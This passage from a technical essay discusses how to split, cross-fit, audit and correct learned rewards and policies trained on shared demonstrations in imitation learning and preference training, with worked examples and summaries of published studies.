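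Suppose the expert chooses a certain action 50% of the time, the clone assigns it a probability of 60%, and $\pi$ always chooses it. The true score is $\log 0.5 = -0.693$, but the learned reward gives $\log 0.6 = -0.511$, which is 0.182 too high. In fresh demonstrations, the expert takes the action half the time, so the correction averages $0.5/0.6 - 1 = -0.167$. Adding it brings the estimate to $-0.678$ and reduces the error to 0.016.

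The same example shows why the correction needs fresh data. Suppose the clone learned its 60% from demonstrations in which the expert happened to take the action 60% of the time. On those demonstrations the correction is $0.6/0.6 - 1 = 0$, so the whole error remains.

In van der Laan and colleagues' simulations with 10,000 recorded trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for a policy computed from the learned reward. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 97.0% and 94.3% of simulations, respectively. With 2,500 trajectories, the fixed policy's bias fell only from 0.046 to 0.036. The researchers used five-fold cross-fitting to estimate the unknown functions, so these improvements mostly show the benefit of the correction and do not show how much worse the results would be without splitting.

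The researchers also reanalysed two economic datasets with cross-fitting throughout. One records 731 episodes of illness, during which employed people decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. Ruling out visits in the first three days reduced the expected number of visits by about 0.22 per episode. The other covers the contraceptive choices of 2,104 couples. Removing sterilisation as an option barely changed the expected number of births, because most affected couples would have switched to temporary contraception.

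In both cases, the restricted behaviour scored higher under the learned reward than the original behaviour. This does not mean that people were better off with fewer options. The log-policy reward gives low scores to rare choices, so removing a rare choice can raise the average, and the score leaves out people's unobserved reasons for making it. Cross-fitting can make a comparison under a learned reward statistically reliable, but the behaviour that scores higher may still not be the better one.

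The theory also requires a finite set of actions, a known discount factor, and an expert who takes every action with at least some fixed positive probability. It therefore does not cover a robot arm with continuous controls or an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation.

### A procedure for demonstrations

The steps below are a proposal for adapting cross-fitting to a system that learns features, a reward and a policy from one set of demonstrations. The published systems described later use parts of this procedure, but none is a test of the full procedure.

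1. Decide what will be new when the system is in use. If it will serve new people, split the demonstrations by demonstrator. If it will face new tasks or new rooms, split by task or scene. Keep each demonstration whole, and keep copies or edited versions with the original.
2. Divide the demonstrations into $K$ folds before training anything on them. A general-purpose pretrained model is fine as a starting point if its training data did not include these demonstrations.
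3. In each fold, learn the features and the reward, clone a policy, and carry out any reinforcement learning, using only that fold's demonstrations.
4. Choose settings such as the length of training through a further split inside the fold. This is nested cross-fitting.
5. Put the learned rewards on a common scale. For example, score a fixed set of ordinary attempts with each reward, then subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation.
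6. Score each fold's policy with the rewards from the other folds only.
7. Average these scores.

Splitting before learning the features matters because a later split leaves most of the inflation in place, as the feature-selection example showed. Step 6 also protects against a policy that has exploited errors in its own reward. Another fold's reward has different sampling errors, so fitting the errors in its own reward does not raise the policy's score.

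With more than two folds, a policy trained on a single fold would have few demonstrations to learn from. A developer could instead train the policy on four of five folds and fit the scoring reward on the fifth. The two sets of demonstrations can differ in size but must not overlap.

This procedure uses cross-fitting, as double machine learning does, but lacks its orthogonal correction. If regularisation halves every weight in the Gaussian example's reward, the pooled score averages 0.5 instead of 1, regardless of the number of folds. The correction by van der Laan and colleagues works for the log-policy reward. A neural discriminator would need a different correction, and its output may not correspond to a fixed quantity that a correction could target.

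### How many folds?

In the Gaussian example, with 50 demonstrations and 100 features, reusing all the demonstrations gave an average score of 3 when the true value was 1. Scoring across folds gives an average of exactly 1 for any number of folds, because the sampling errors in different folds are unrelated. The variance of the pooled score is

$$\frac{4}{n} + \frac{2d}{n^2}\cdot\frac{K}{K-1}$$

The first term reflects chance variation in how the experts behaved across the whole sample. The second reflects accidental resemblance between folds.

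| Scoring method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same demonstrations for both | 3 | 0.40 |
| 2 folds | 1 | 0.49 |
| 5 folds | 1 | 0.42 |
| 10 folds | 1 | 0.41 |
| 50 folds (leave-one-out) | 1 | 0.40 |

Leave-one-out scoring compares each of the 50 demonstrations only with the other 49. It removes all the bias and is almost exactly as precise as full reuse. Using five folds gives most of the improvement over a half-and-half split.

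Swapping the halves adds no information here, because policy A's score under reward B and policy B's score under reward A are both $\bar x_A\cdot\bar x_B$. Real rewards and policies are less symmetrical, so swapping should usually add some information, but the two scores will still be related. Treating them as independent measurements would make the result look more certain than it is.

The table also leaves out the effect of sample size on the policy. In the Gaussian example, a policy copied from one demonstration is as good on average as a policy copied from 50. That is rarely true in practice, so leave-one-out is realistic only when the policy trains on the larger side of the split and a single demonstration is enough to define the scoring reward.

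### What the pooled score describes

In double machine learning, every fold gives an estimate of the same quantity, such as the effect of a drug. That effect doesn't depend on how the researcher split the patients, so the estimates can be averaged into a single estimate of it. When cross-fitting is applied to rewards and policies, each fold produces its own policy with its own true value. The pooled score therefore estimates how well the training procedure does on average with the amount of data used in each fold.

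Developers would normally want to retrain on all the demonstrations before deployment, but the pooled score does not measure that final policy. In the earlier example with 100 equally likely states, a policy cloned from half of 100 demonstrations has learned the right action for 39.5% of the expert's situations. Training on four-fifths of them raises this to 55.2%, and training on all of them raises it to 63.4%. Splitting the demonstrations in half would therefore give an estimate of 39.5%, which is correct for the policies trained on each half but 24 percentage points too low for the final policy.

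The final policy will often be better than the pooled score suggests, but it may not be if reinforcement learning exploits the new reward in a way that it did not exploit the fold rewards. Scoring the final policy with the fold rewards would not be a reliable check, because the policy has trained on the demonstrations used to train all of those rewards.

One solution is to deploy the fold policies themselves, choosing one at random before each attempt. The pooled score then describes the deployed system, but each policy has learned from less data. Another is to hold out some demonstrations for evaluating the final policy and also test it directly on the task.

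Choosing between cross-fitted reward designs by their pooled scores brings back the winner's curse, so the best of ten designs needs a fresh test. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response* (Guo, Jordan and Zhou, 2022) analyses a similar bias that arises when a company uses estimated costs to choose the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs.

### What developers have split so far

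Cross-fitting can be used to label training data as well as to score a finished policy. Reward models fitted on some folds of the recordings label the others, and one policy then trains on all the recordings. This prevents a model from labelling recordings it has memorised. But it leaves no independent way to score the final policy, which has learned from every fold and every reward model.

The 2020 system by Żołna and colleagues for learning from stored robot recordings uses a partial form of cross-fitting, since its reward model trains on only half of the unlabelled recordings. Even if the reward model memorises that half as failures, a success in the other half could still receive a high reward.

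The split does not protect the half of the recordings that trained the reward model, or the demonstrations, which the system uses in both stages. Full cross-fitting would train a second reward model on the other half and have each model label only recordings it was not trained on. The researchers tried a few alternatives and found that the simple split was enough to prevent overconfident rewards. Their published comparisons combine the split with data augmentation, so they do not show how much the split contributed.

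In *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to write tests for computer code. They divided the training data into three equal parts, one each for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and reinforcement learning, and kept all the code from any one repository in the same part. This is close to splitting demonstrations by demonstrator, since code in one repository tends to share authors and habits.

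The researchers probably lost little by separating the data, because their dataset contained 62,103 pieces of code to test and computing costs limited them to 10,000 examples for the reward model and 1,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The model itself wrote the tests used for fine-tuning, and the reward model learned to predict the scores given by a program that checks for features such as correct syntax, so the example also differs from learning a reward from people. The researchers did not compare separate data with shared data, so their good results are not evidence that separating the data helped.

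*PAVE*, from August 2026, does include such a comparison. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, first train a robot policy on demonstrations and then improve it using its own attempts. A model called a critic looks at each moment of an attempt and predicts how well the rest will go. The system divides attempts into chunks of 20 actions and gives each chunk a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{reward during the chunk} + \text{predicted value at its end} - \text{predicted value at its start}$$

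The top 30% of chunks for each task get a positive label, and the rest get a negative one. The policy trains on all the chunks, with the label as an input, and is always given the positive label at deployment.

Memorisation would make these labels useless. If the critic had memorised how every attempt turned out, its prediction at the start of a chunk would already include everything that followed. Every chunk would then score 0, and the top 30% would be arbitrary. *PAVE* therefore trains two critics, each on a different half of the attempts, and uses each to label only the half it was not trained on. *PAVE* also groups related attempts together, uses a nested split for choices such as when to stop training, and warns against using an encoder fine-tuned on the full set of attempts.

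The table compares this with a single critic that labels its own training data. The error is the critic's average error on a separate set of attempts, on a scale of length 1. The success rates are for two simulated benchmarks with altered conditions, averaged over five training runs.

| Labelling method | Updates per critic | Error on new attempts | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
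| One critic, no split | 8,000 | 0.054 | 84.8% | 43.4% |
| Two folds | 8,000 | 0.048 | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| Two folds, same total updates as one critic | 4,000 | Not reported | 84.1% | 42.7% |
| Five folds | 8,000 | 0.047 | 84.7% | 43.3% |

The two-fold version did best, but I don't think this is good evidence for cross-fitting, because its two critics received twice as much training in total. When Zhao and colleagues kept the total the same, two folds did slightly worse than no split. Five folds also protect against memorisation and give each critic more data than two folds do, but the resulting policy was no better than with no split.

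When the researchers removed the split, *PAVE*'s success rate fell by about two points, but almost any other change to its default settings lowered success by a similar amount. Labelling the top 40% of chunks as positive instead of the top 30%, for example, lowered success on LIBERO-Plus to 84.5%. The drop from removing the split may therefore have more to do with how well the defaults suited each other than with memorisation.

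The error figures are puzzling too. They measure error on attempts that none of the critics had seen, so they show how well a critic generalises, not whether it labels its own training data badly. The single critic trained on twice as many attempts as each of the two-fold critics, so it should, if anything, have done better. A more direct test would compare each critic's error on its own training attempts with its error on new ones.

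*PAVE* also differs from the case of shared demonstrations in that its critics learned from the robot's attempts and their outcomes, not from demonstrations. The demonstrations automatically received positive labels, without a critic evaluating them. The comparison is about as close as published robotics work comes to testing cross-fitting, but it doesn't show what would happen if the reward came from the demonstrations.

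### A simple audit

Full cross-fitting requires training several policies. To find out whether there is a problem, a developer can start with a test that takes much less compute. They set aside a few demonstrations before any training, train one reward and one policy as usual, and compare the reward's scores on the demonstrations it was trained on with its scores on the ones set aside.

$$\text{gap} = \text{average score of used demonstrations} - \text{average score of held-out demonstrations}$$

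In the Gaussian example, suppose 40 demonstrations train the system and 10 are held out. The training demonstrations score 3.5 on average and the held-out ones score 1. The expected gap is $100/40 = 2.5$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so ten held-out demonstrations are usually enough to reveal it. Detecting a smaller gap would take more demonstrations. In the 2019 block-lifting study, 25 held-out demonstrations similarly revealed that the discriminator had memorised its training set.

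The held-out demonstrations should be chosen at random from the same people and settings as the training demonstrations, so that the gap between the two sets measures memorisation. If the held-out demonstrations all come from a new operator, the gap also includes the difference between operators, which is worth measuring separately.

A large gap shows that the reward has learned quirks of its sample, but not that the policy has gained from them, since the policy may be unable to reproduce them, as with the block layouts. The developer can check this by measuring whether the policy's behaviour is closer to the used demonstrations than to the held-out ones. If both gaps are large, the next step is to fit a second reward to demonstrations that the policy has not used and score the policy with it. A reward fitted to only ten demonstrations would be noisy, so this step may require new recordings.

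Another useful check is to compare the policy's score with that of the held-out demonstrations. If the policy scores far higher, it may be excellent, or it may be exploiting a flaw in the reward. A person can often tell which is the case by watching a few of the policy's attempts.

A small gap is evidence only against memorisation, because a habit that all the operators share raises both averages equally. If a developer changes the reward because of the audit, the held-out demonstrations have influenced the design, so a second audit on them will tend to look better than it should.

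## When is reuse safe, and what does splitting cost?

Splitting leaves fewer demonstrations for training the policy, so the policy usually makes more mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives an upper bound on the error rate of a cloned policy, and halving the demonstrations doubles that bound.

A cloned policy makes no mistakes on its own demonstrations, so testing it on them understates its error rate by the full true rate. If splitting the demonstrations doubles the true error rate, it adds as much real error as the inflation it removes. For example, splitting would replace a policy that errs on 1% of steps but looks perfect with one that errs on 2% and is measured accurately. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing a 100-step task without a mistake would fall from 37% to 13%.

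The exact trade-off depends on how often the expert encounters each state. The table uses the earlier example of 100 equally likely states, where a cloned policy has learned the right action only for states in its training data.

| Demonstrations available | Right action, cloning all of them | Right action, cloning half | Inflation when all are reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 10% | 82 points |
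| 140 | 76% | 51% | 24 points |
| 200 | 87% | 63% | 13 points |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | under 0.1 points |

With 200 demonstrations, or two per state, splitting removes 13 points of inflation but lowers the policy's real accuracy by 23 points. With 20, both policies are poor, and the inflation from reuse is much larger than the accuracy lost by splitting. With 1,000, the choice makes little difference.

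If there is another way to judge the policy, losing training data matters more than inflating the score. When a simulator can check whether the robot lifted the block, nobody needs the inflated score, and halving the demonstrations only makes the robot worse. When the learned reward is the only way to judge the policy, an inflated score may lead people to use a bad policy. A smaller holdout is often a good compromise. Holding back 10 of 100 demonstrations lowers the share of correct actions only from 63% to 60%.

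More data doesn't remove every kind of error. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) extends the theory of behavior cloning to infinite families of policies, and its error bound includes a separate term for cases where no policy in the family can match the expert. When that mismatch causes most of the mistakes, training the policy on only half the demonstrations should do less damage.

### Models that barely depend on any one example

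A reward inflates a demonstration's score because that demonstration helped train it. If each demonstration has very little influence on the reward, the inflation is small even without a split.

Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, proved a version of this for two-stage estimates, such as the earlier estimate of a drug's effect. Their condition, leave-one-out stability, limits how much the first-stage model's output changes when one of the $n$ observations is replaced with a fresh one and the model is refit. Both stages can use all the data if this change shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the estimate is Neyman-orthogonal, and the first stage is reasonably accurate. The threshold is $1/\sqrt n$ because ordinary sampling error is of that size, so a bias that shrinks faster becomes negligible beside it as $n$ grows.

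Bagging can make a model stable. The analyst fits many models, each on a random subsample of $m$ of the $n$ observations, and averages their predictions. Any one observation appears in only a fraction $m/n$ of the subsamples, which limits its influence. The theorem applies when $m$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

Chen and colleagues tested this with nearest-neighbour models, which predict by copying the outcome of the most similar observation. The table shows how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in simulations with 50 observations.

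| Observations in each subsample | Reuse | Two-fold cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 | 91.7% | 86.6% |
| About 35 | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| All 50 | 0% | 80.5% |

In the last row, every observation is its own nearest neighbour, so the model predicts every outcome perfectly and leaves no variation for estimating the effect. With small subsamples, reuse beat cross-fitting, probably because its models could use all 50 observations instead of 25. With 1,000 observations and small subsamples, the two methods were closer, at 94.6% and 92.2%.

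Small subsamples make a model more stable but can also make it too crude. In a test of random forests with 50 observations and five background variables, small subsamples gave a bias of about 0.10 with or without cross-fitting. Larger subsamples reduced it to 0.02 or less.

The Gaussian example suggests roughly how many demonstrations this kind of safety would require. With 50 demonstrations and 100 features, the inflation of 2 is five times the score's standard deviation of 0.40. With 2,500 demonstrations, both are about 0.04, but most of the robot studies described earlier had a few hundred demonstrations at most. With only 10 features, about 25 demonstrations are enough to make the two equal, which is a good argument for simple rewards. Bagging would help less, because with 100 demonstrations each reward would have to be trained on fewer than 10.

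The theorem is also limited to estimating a number, and doesn't cover a policy that searches for behaviour the reward scores highly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that a series of stable steps can be unstable as a whole if each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Checking the features, the reward and the policy separately would therefore not be enough to show that the whole system is stable.

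### Correcting the score instead of splitting

Stability is hard to achieve when the number of features grows along with the number of observations. In the example by Jain and colleagues where every action earns the same reward, the same-sample estimate of a policy's value is then wrong after one training step, however large the dataset. With $K$ actions, a reward of $c$, a step size of $\eta$ and $\varphi$ observations per feature, it settles at

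$$c - \frac{\eta c\,(K-1)}{\varphi}$$

With two actions and a step size of 1, the shortfall is 50% at two observations per feature, 10% at ten, and 1% at 100. Collecting more observations reduces the shortfall only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of observations.

Their remedy estimates how much each observation contributed to its own prediction and removes that amount. Suppose $N$ observations with $d$ features trained the model for one action. After one step, its prediction for observation $i$ is

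$$g(x_i) = \frac{\eta c}{N}\,x_i\cdot x_i + \frac{\eta c}{N}\sum_{j\ne i} x_i\cdot x_j$$

The first term compares the observation with itself and averages $\eta c\,d/N$. The correction subtracts this average from the prediction before comparing the result with the recorded reward. Over many steps, an observation's early influence also changes later steps, so the full correction adds up contributions from all of training, with weights calculated from the training record. It is called an Onsager correction, after a similar term in statistical physics, and doesn't require retraining.

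A similar correction works in the Gaussian example. Subtracting the inflation of 2 makes the shared score correct on average and as precise as leave-one-out scoring, but it requires knowing how large the demonstrations' quirks are.

In simulations with 2,048 features, the corrected estimate had a typical error of 0.0183, compared with 0.0185 for the better of two versions of ten-fold cross-fitting, which took much longer to run. The correction was also a better guide to when to stop training. Ten-fold cross-validation evaluates models trained on nine-tenths of the data, and the best stopping point for them may not be the best for a model trained on all of it.

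The proof does not cover shared demonstrations. It assumes normally distributed inputs and a logging policy that picks actions at random with known probabilities, regardless of the situation. Human demonstrators choose actions based on the situation. The proof also assumes that the policy under evaluation is independent of the data, but a policy cloned from the data depends on it.

### Two cases from preference training

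Two recent studies of language models seem to favour reuse, but both concern preferences between answers, not demonstrations.

In *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia trained a reward model on 82,000 pairs of answers. When they trained the policy on prompts unfamiliar to the reward model, inaccurate rewards often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They therefore took the policy's prompts from the reward model's training set.

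This reuses only the prompts. The policy wrote eight new answers to each one and learned from their scores, instead of copying the preferred answers used to train the reward model. The result still suggests that when demonstrations are split, the reward and the policy should be trained on the same situations. For example, two people could each demonstrate a task from the same starting position, with one recording used for the reward and the other for the policy. The recordings would have different accidental quirks, but neither model would face unfamiliar situations.

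The other study, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), ran four rounds of preference training, each time collecting preferences about the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The preferences came from a large reward model used in place of human judges. Training each new reward model on data pooled from all rounds so far gave the best policies, especially when every round restarted from the original fine-tuned model. Improvements became smaller after three rounds.

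Pooling also gave the last reward model up to four times as much data as the latest round alone. When the researchers sampled from all rounds but kept the dataset the size of one round, the policies were only slightly better than with the latest round alone. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from having more data.

Wolf and colleagues used separate parts of their dataset for fine-tuning, preferences and policy training, so they never varied whether the reward and the policy shared demonstrations. Each round also added new judgements of the policy's current behaviour, which a fixed set of demonstrations cannot provide.

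### Splitting each measurement

Data thinning divides every observation into two independent parts, instead of putting whole observations on one side or the other. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, show how to do this for several common distributions. For a measurement $x$ from a normal distribution with known variance $\sigma^2$, choose the share $\epsilon$ of the information that the first part should receive, then draw

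$$X_1 \sim N\big(\epsilon x,\ \epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2\big), \qquad X_2 = x - X_1$$

With $\epsilon = \tfrac12$, this means adding a random number $w$ of variance $\sigma^2/4$ to half of $x$ and subtracting it from the other half. The noise already in $x$ shifts the two parts in the same direction, while $w$ shifts them in opposite directions. Their covariance is $\sigma^2/4 - \sigma^2/4 = 0$, so these normal variables are independent.

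Suppose a robot's gripping speed measures 4, with a variance of 1, and the random draw is 0.3. The two parts are 2.3 and 1.7. Doubling them gives 4.6 and 3.4, which are independent measurements of the same underlying speed, each with a variance of 2.

In the Gaussian example, thinning all 50 demonstrations would give the reward and the policy the same amount of information as splitting them into two groups of 25, because all the demonstrations are equally informative. Thinning has an advantage when a few demonstrations matter much more than the rest.

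Suppose ten recordings are used to estimate how a person's grip responds to a block's weight. Nine blocks weigh 1 unit more than average and one weighs 9 units more. If the response is proportional to the difference in weight, the information in each recording is proportional to that difference squared, so the total is $9 + 81 = 90$. Splitting the recordings five and five leaves one side with 85 and the other with 5. Thinning gives each side 45, which makes the worse side's estimate three times as precise. Neufeld and colleagues found a similar advantage in simulations with 42 observations, one of which held most of the information. A set of demonstrations with one rare recovery from a mistake has the same problem, since a split would put that recovery in the training data of only one of the two models.

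Thinning will not work on written answers. Text consists of choices from a fixed list of tokens, and Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* that nobody can thin even a single yes-or-no outcome without knowing its probability. The outcome cannot be the sum of two independent parts, because if each part can take at least two values, their sum can take at least three. The proof also rules out every other way of combining the parts, and a similar argument covers choices from longer lists.

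Robot trajectories are continuous, but they rarely meet the other conditions. Successive positions depend on each other, so thinning a whole path requires knowing all the variances and covariances. If the assumed variance is wrong, the two parts remain correlated. In the Gaussian example, assuming a variance of 0.5 when the true value is 1 would leave half of the inflation. Adding noise to a recorded path can also produce movements that would have dropped the block.

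Demonstrations from people with different strategies are harder still to split. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, studied data that fall into unknown groups. Suppose half the operators approach the block from around −3 and half from around +3, with a variance of 1 within each group. The overall variance is 10. Thinning the data with this overall variance produces two parts with a correlation of −0.82 within each group, so they are far from independent. The right variance to use is 1, but finding it requires knowing which recordings belong to the same group, which is often what the analyst wanted to learn. In simulations by Hivert and colleagues, using the overall variance produced too many false positives.

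Thinning may be practical for a short list of summary features, such as the average speed over a long recording, if earlier recordings give a good estimate of their variances. Those features could train or test a reward, but training a cloned policy requires the recorded actions.

### How a held-out set wears out

The audit, like any test that guides changes to the system, becomes less reliable when it is repeated on the same held-out demonstrations. Even useless models can appear to improve this way. Suppose a developer has 100 held-out recordings, half by people and half by a robot, and 100 discriminators that guess at random which is which. The developer tests each discriminator, reverses the answers of those that scored below 50%, and combines them all by majority vote. The combined discriminator will get about 79% right on the held-out recordings and 50% right on new ones, even though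 the developer saw only the 100 scores and never the recordings.

The reusable holdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, limits what each test reveals about the held-out data. The developer submits a function that gives each example a score between 0 and 1, and an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the function's average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two averages are close, the developer learns only that they agree; otherwise, the developer gets a noisy estimate of the true average. This stops the developer from gradually fitting a model to the held-out examples.

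The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) considers this condition an important limit and proposes a mechanism that returns only yes-or-no answers.

Thresholdout suits that audit because it would let a developer repeat the audit after changing the reward. But with few demonstrations, the noise it adds would be a serious problem. Each of 25 held-out demonstrations can move the average by up to 4 percentage points, so noise large enough to hide the effect of any one of them would also hide modest overfitting.

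A simpler precaution is to use the held-out set to answer only a few questions, and to record only yes or no for each. Ten such answers have 1,024 possible combinations, so the developer could have reached at most 1,024 different final systems, provided nothing else about the held-out set influenced the choices. With 100 held-out demonstrations scored between 0 and 1, by a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), a system fixed in advance has at most a 5% chance of scoring more than 0.12 above its true average. Allowing for all 1,024 possibilities widens that margin to 0.22. The test is still valid with the wider margin, but once the margin is too wide to support a decision, the developer needs new demonstrations.

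### Choosing between the options

No experiment has compared all these options for systems that share demonstrations, so the recommendations below are inferences from the theory, examples and related experiments.

| Conditions | Recommended choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Few demonstrations, with an independent test of success | Reuse them all for training | Splitting would weaken the policy, and the test does not depend on the learned reward |
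| A simple reward whose scores barely change when one demonstration is left out | Reuse, with a small held-out set for the final check | Seeding should add little inflation, but the policy may still exploit the reward |
| Plenty of demonstrations, with little gain from adding more | Split before learning the features | Independence costs the policy very little |
| A decision that depends on the learned reward's score | Hold out demonstrations before any training | The score needs evidence that has not shaped the reward or the policy |
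| A moderate number of demonstrations and affordable training runs, to compare training methods | Cross-fit, then test the winner on fresh data | Every demonstration contributes, but picking the best method brings back the winner's curse |
| Stored recordings that need reward labels | Cross-fit the reward models | No model labels recordings it may have memorised |
| Demonstrations from one person, one language model or one setting | Collect new ones from other sources | A random split leaves shared habits on both sides |
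| A held-out set that has guided many changes | Collect new demonstrations for the final test | The system may have adapted to the old set |
| Only one demonstration | Reuse it for training and test the task directly | There is nothing to split, and the score cannot separate skill from imitation of one recording |
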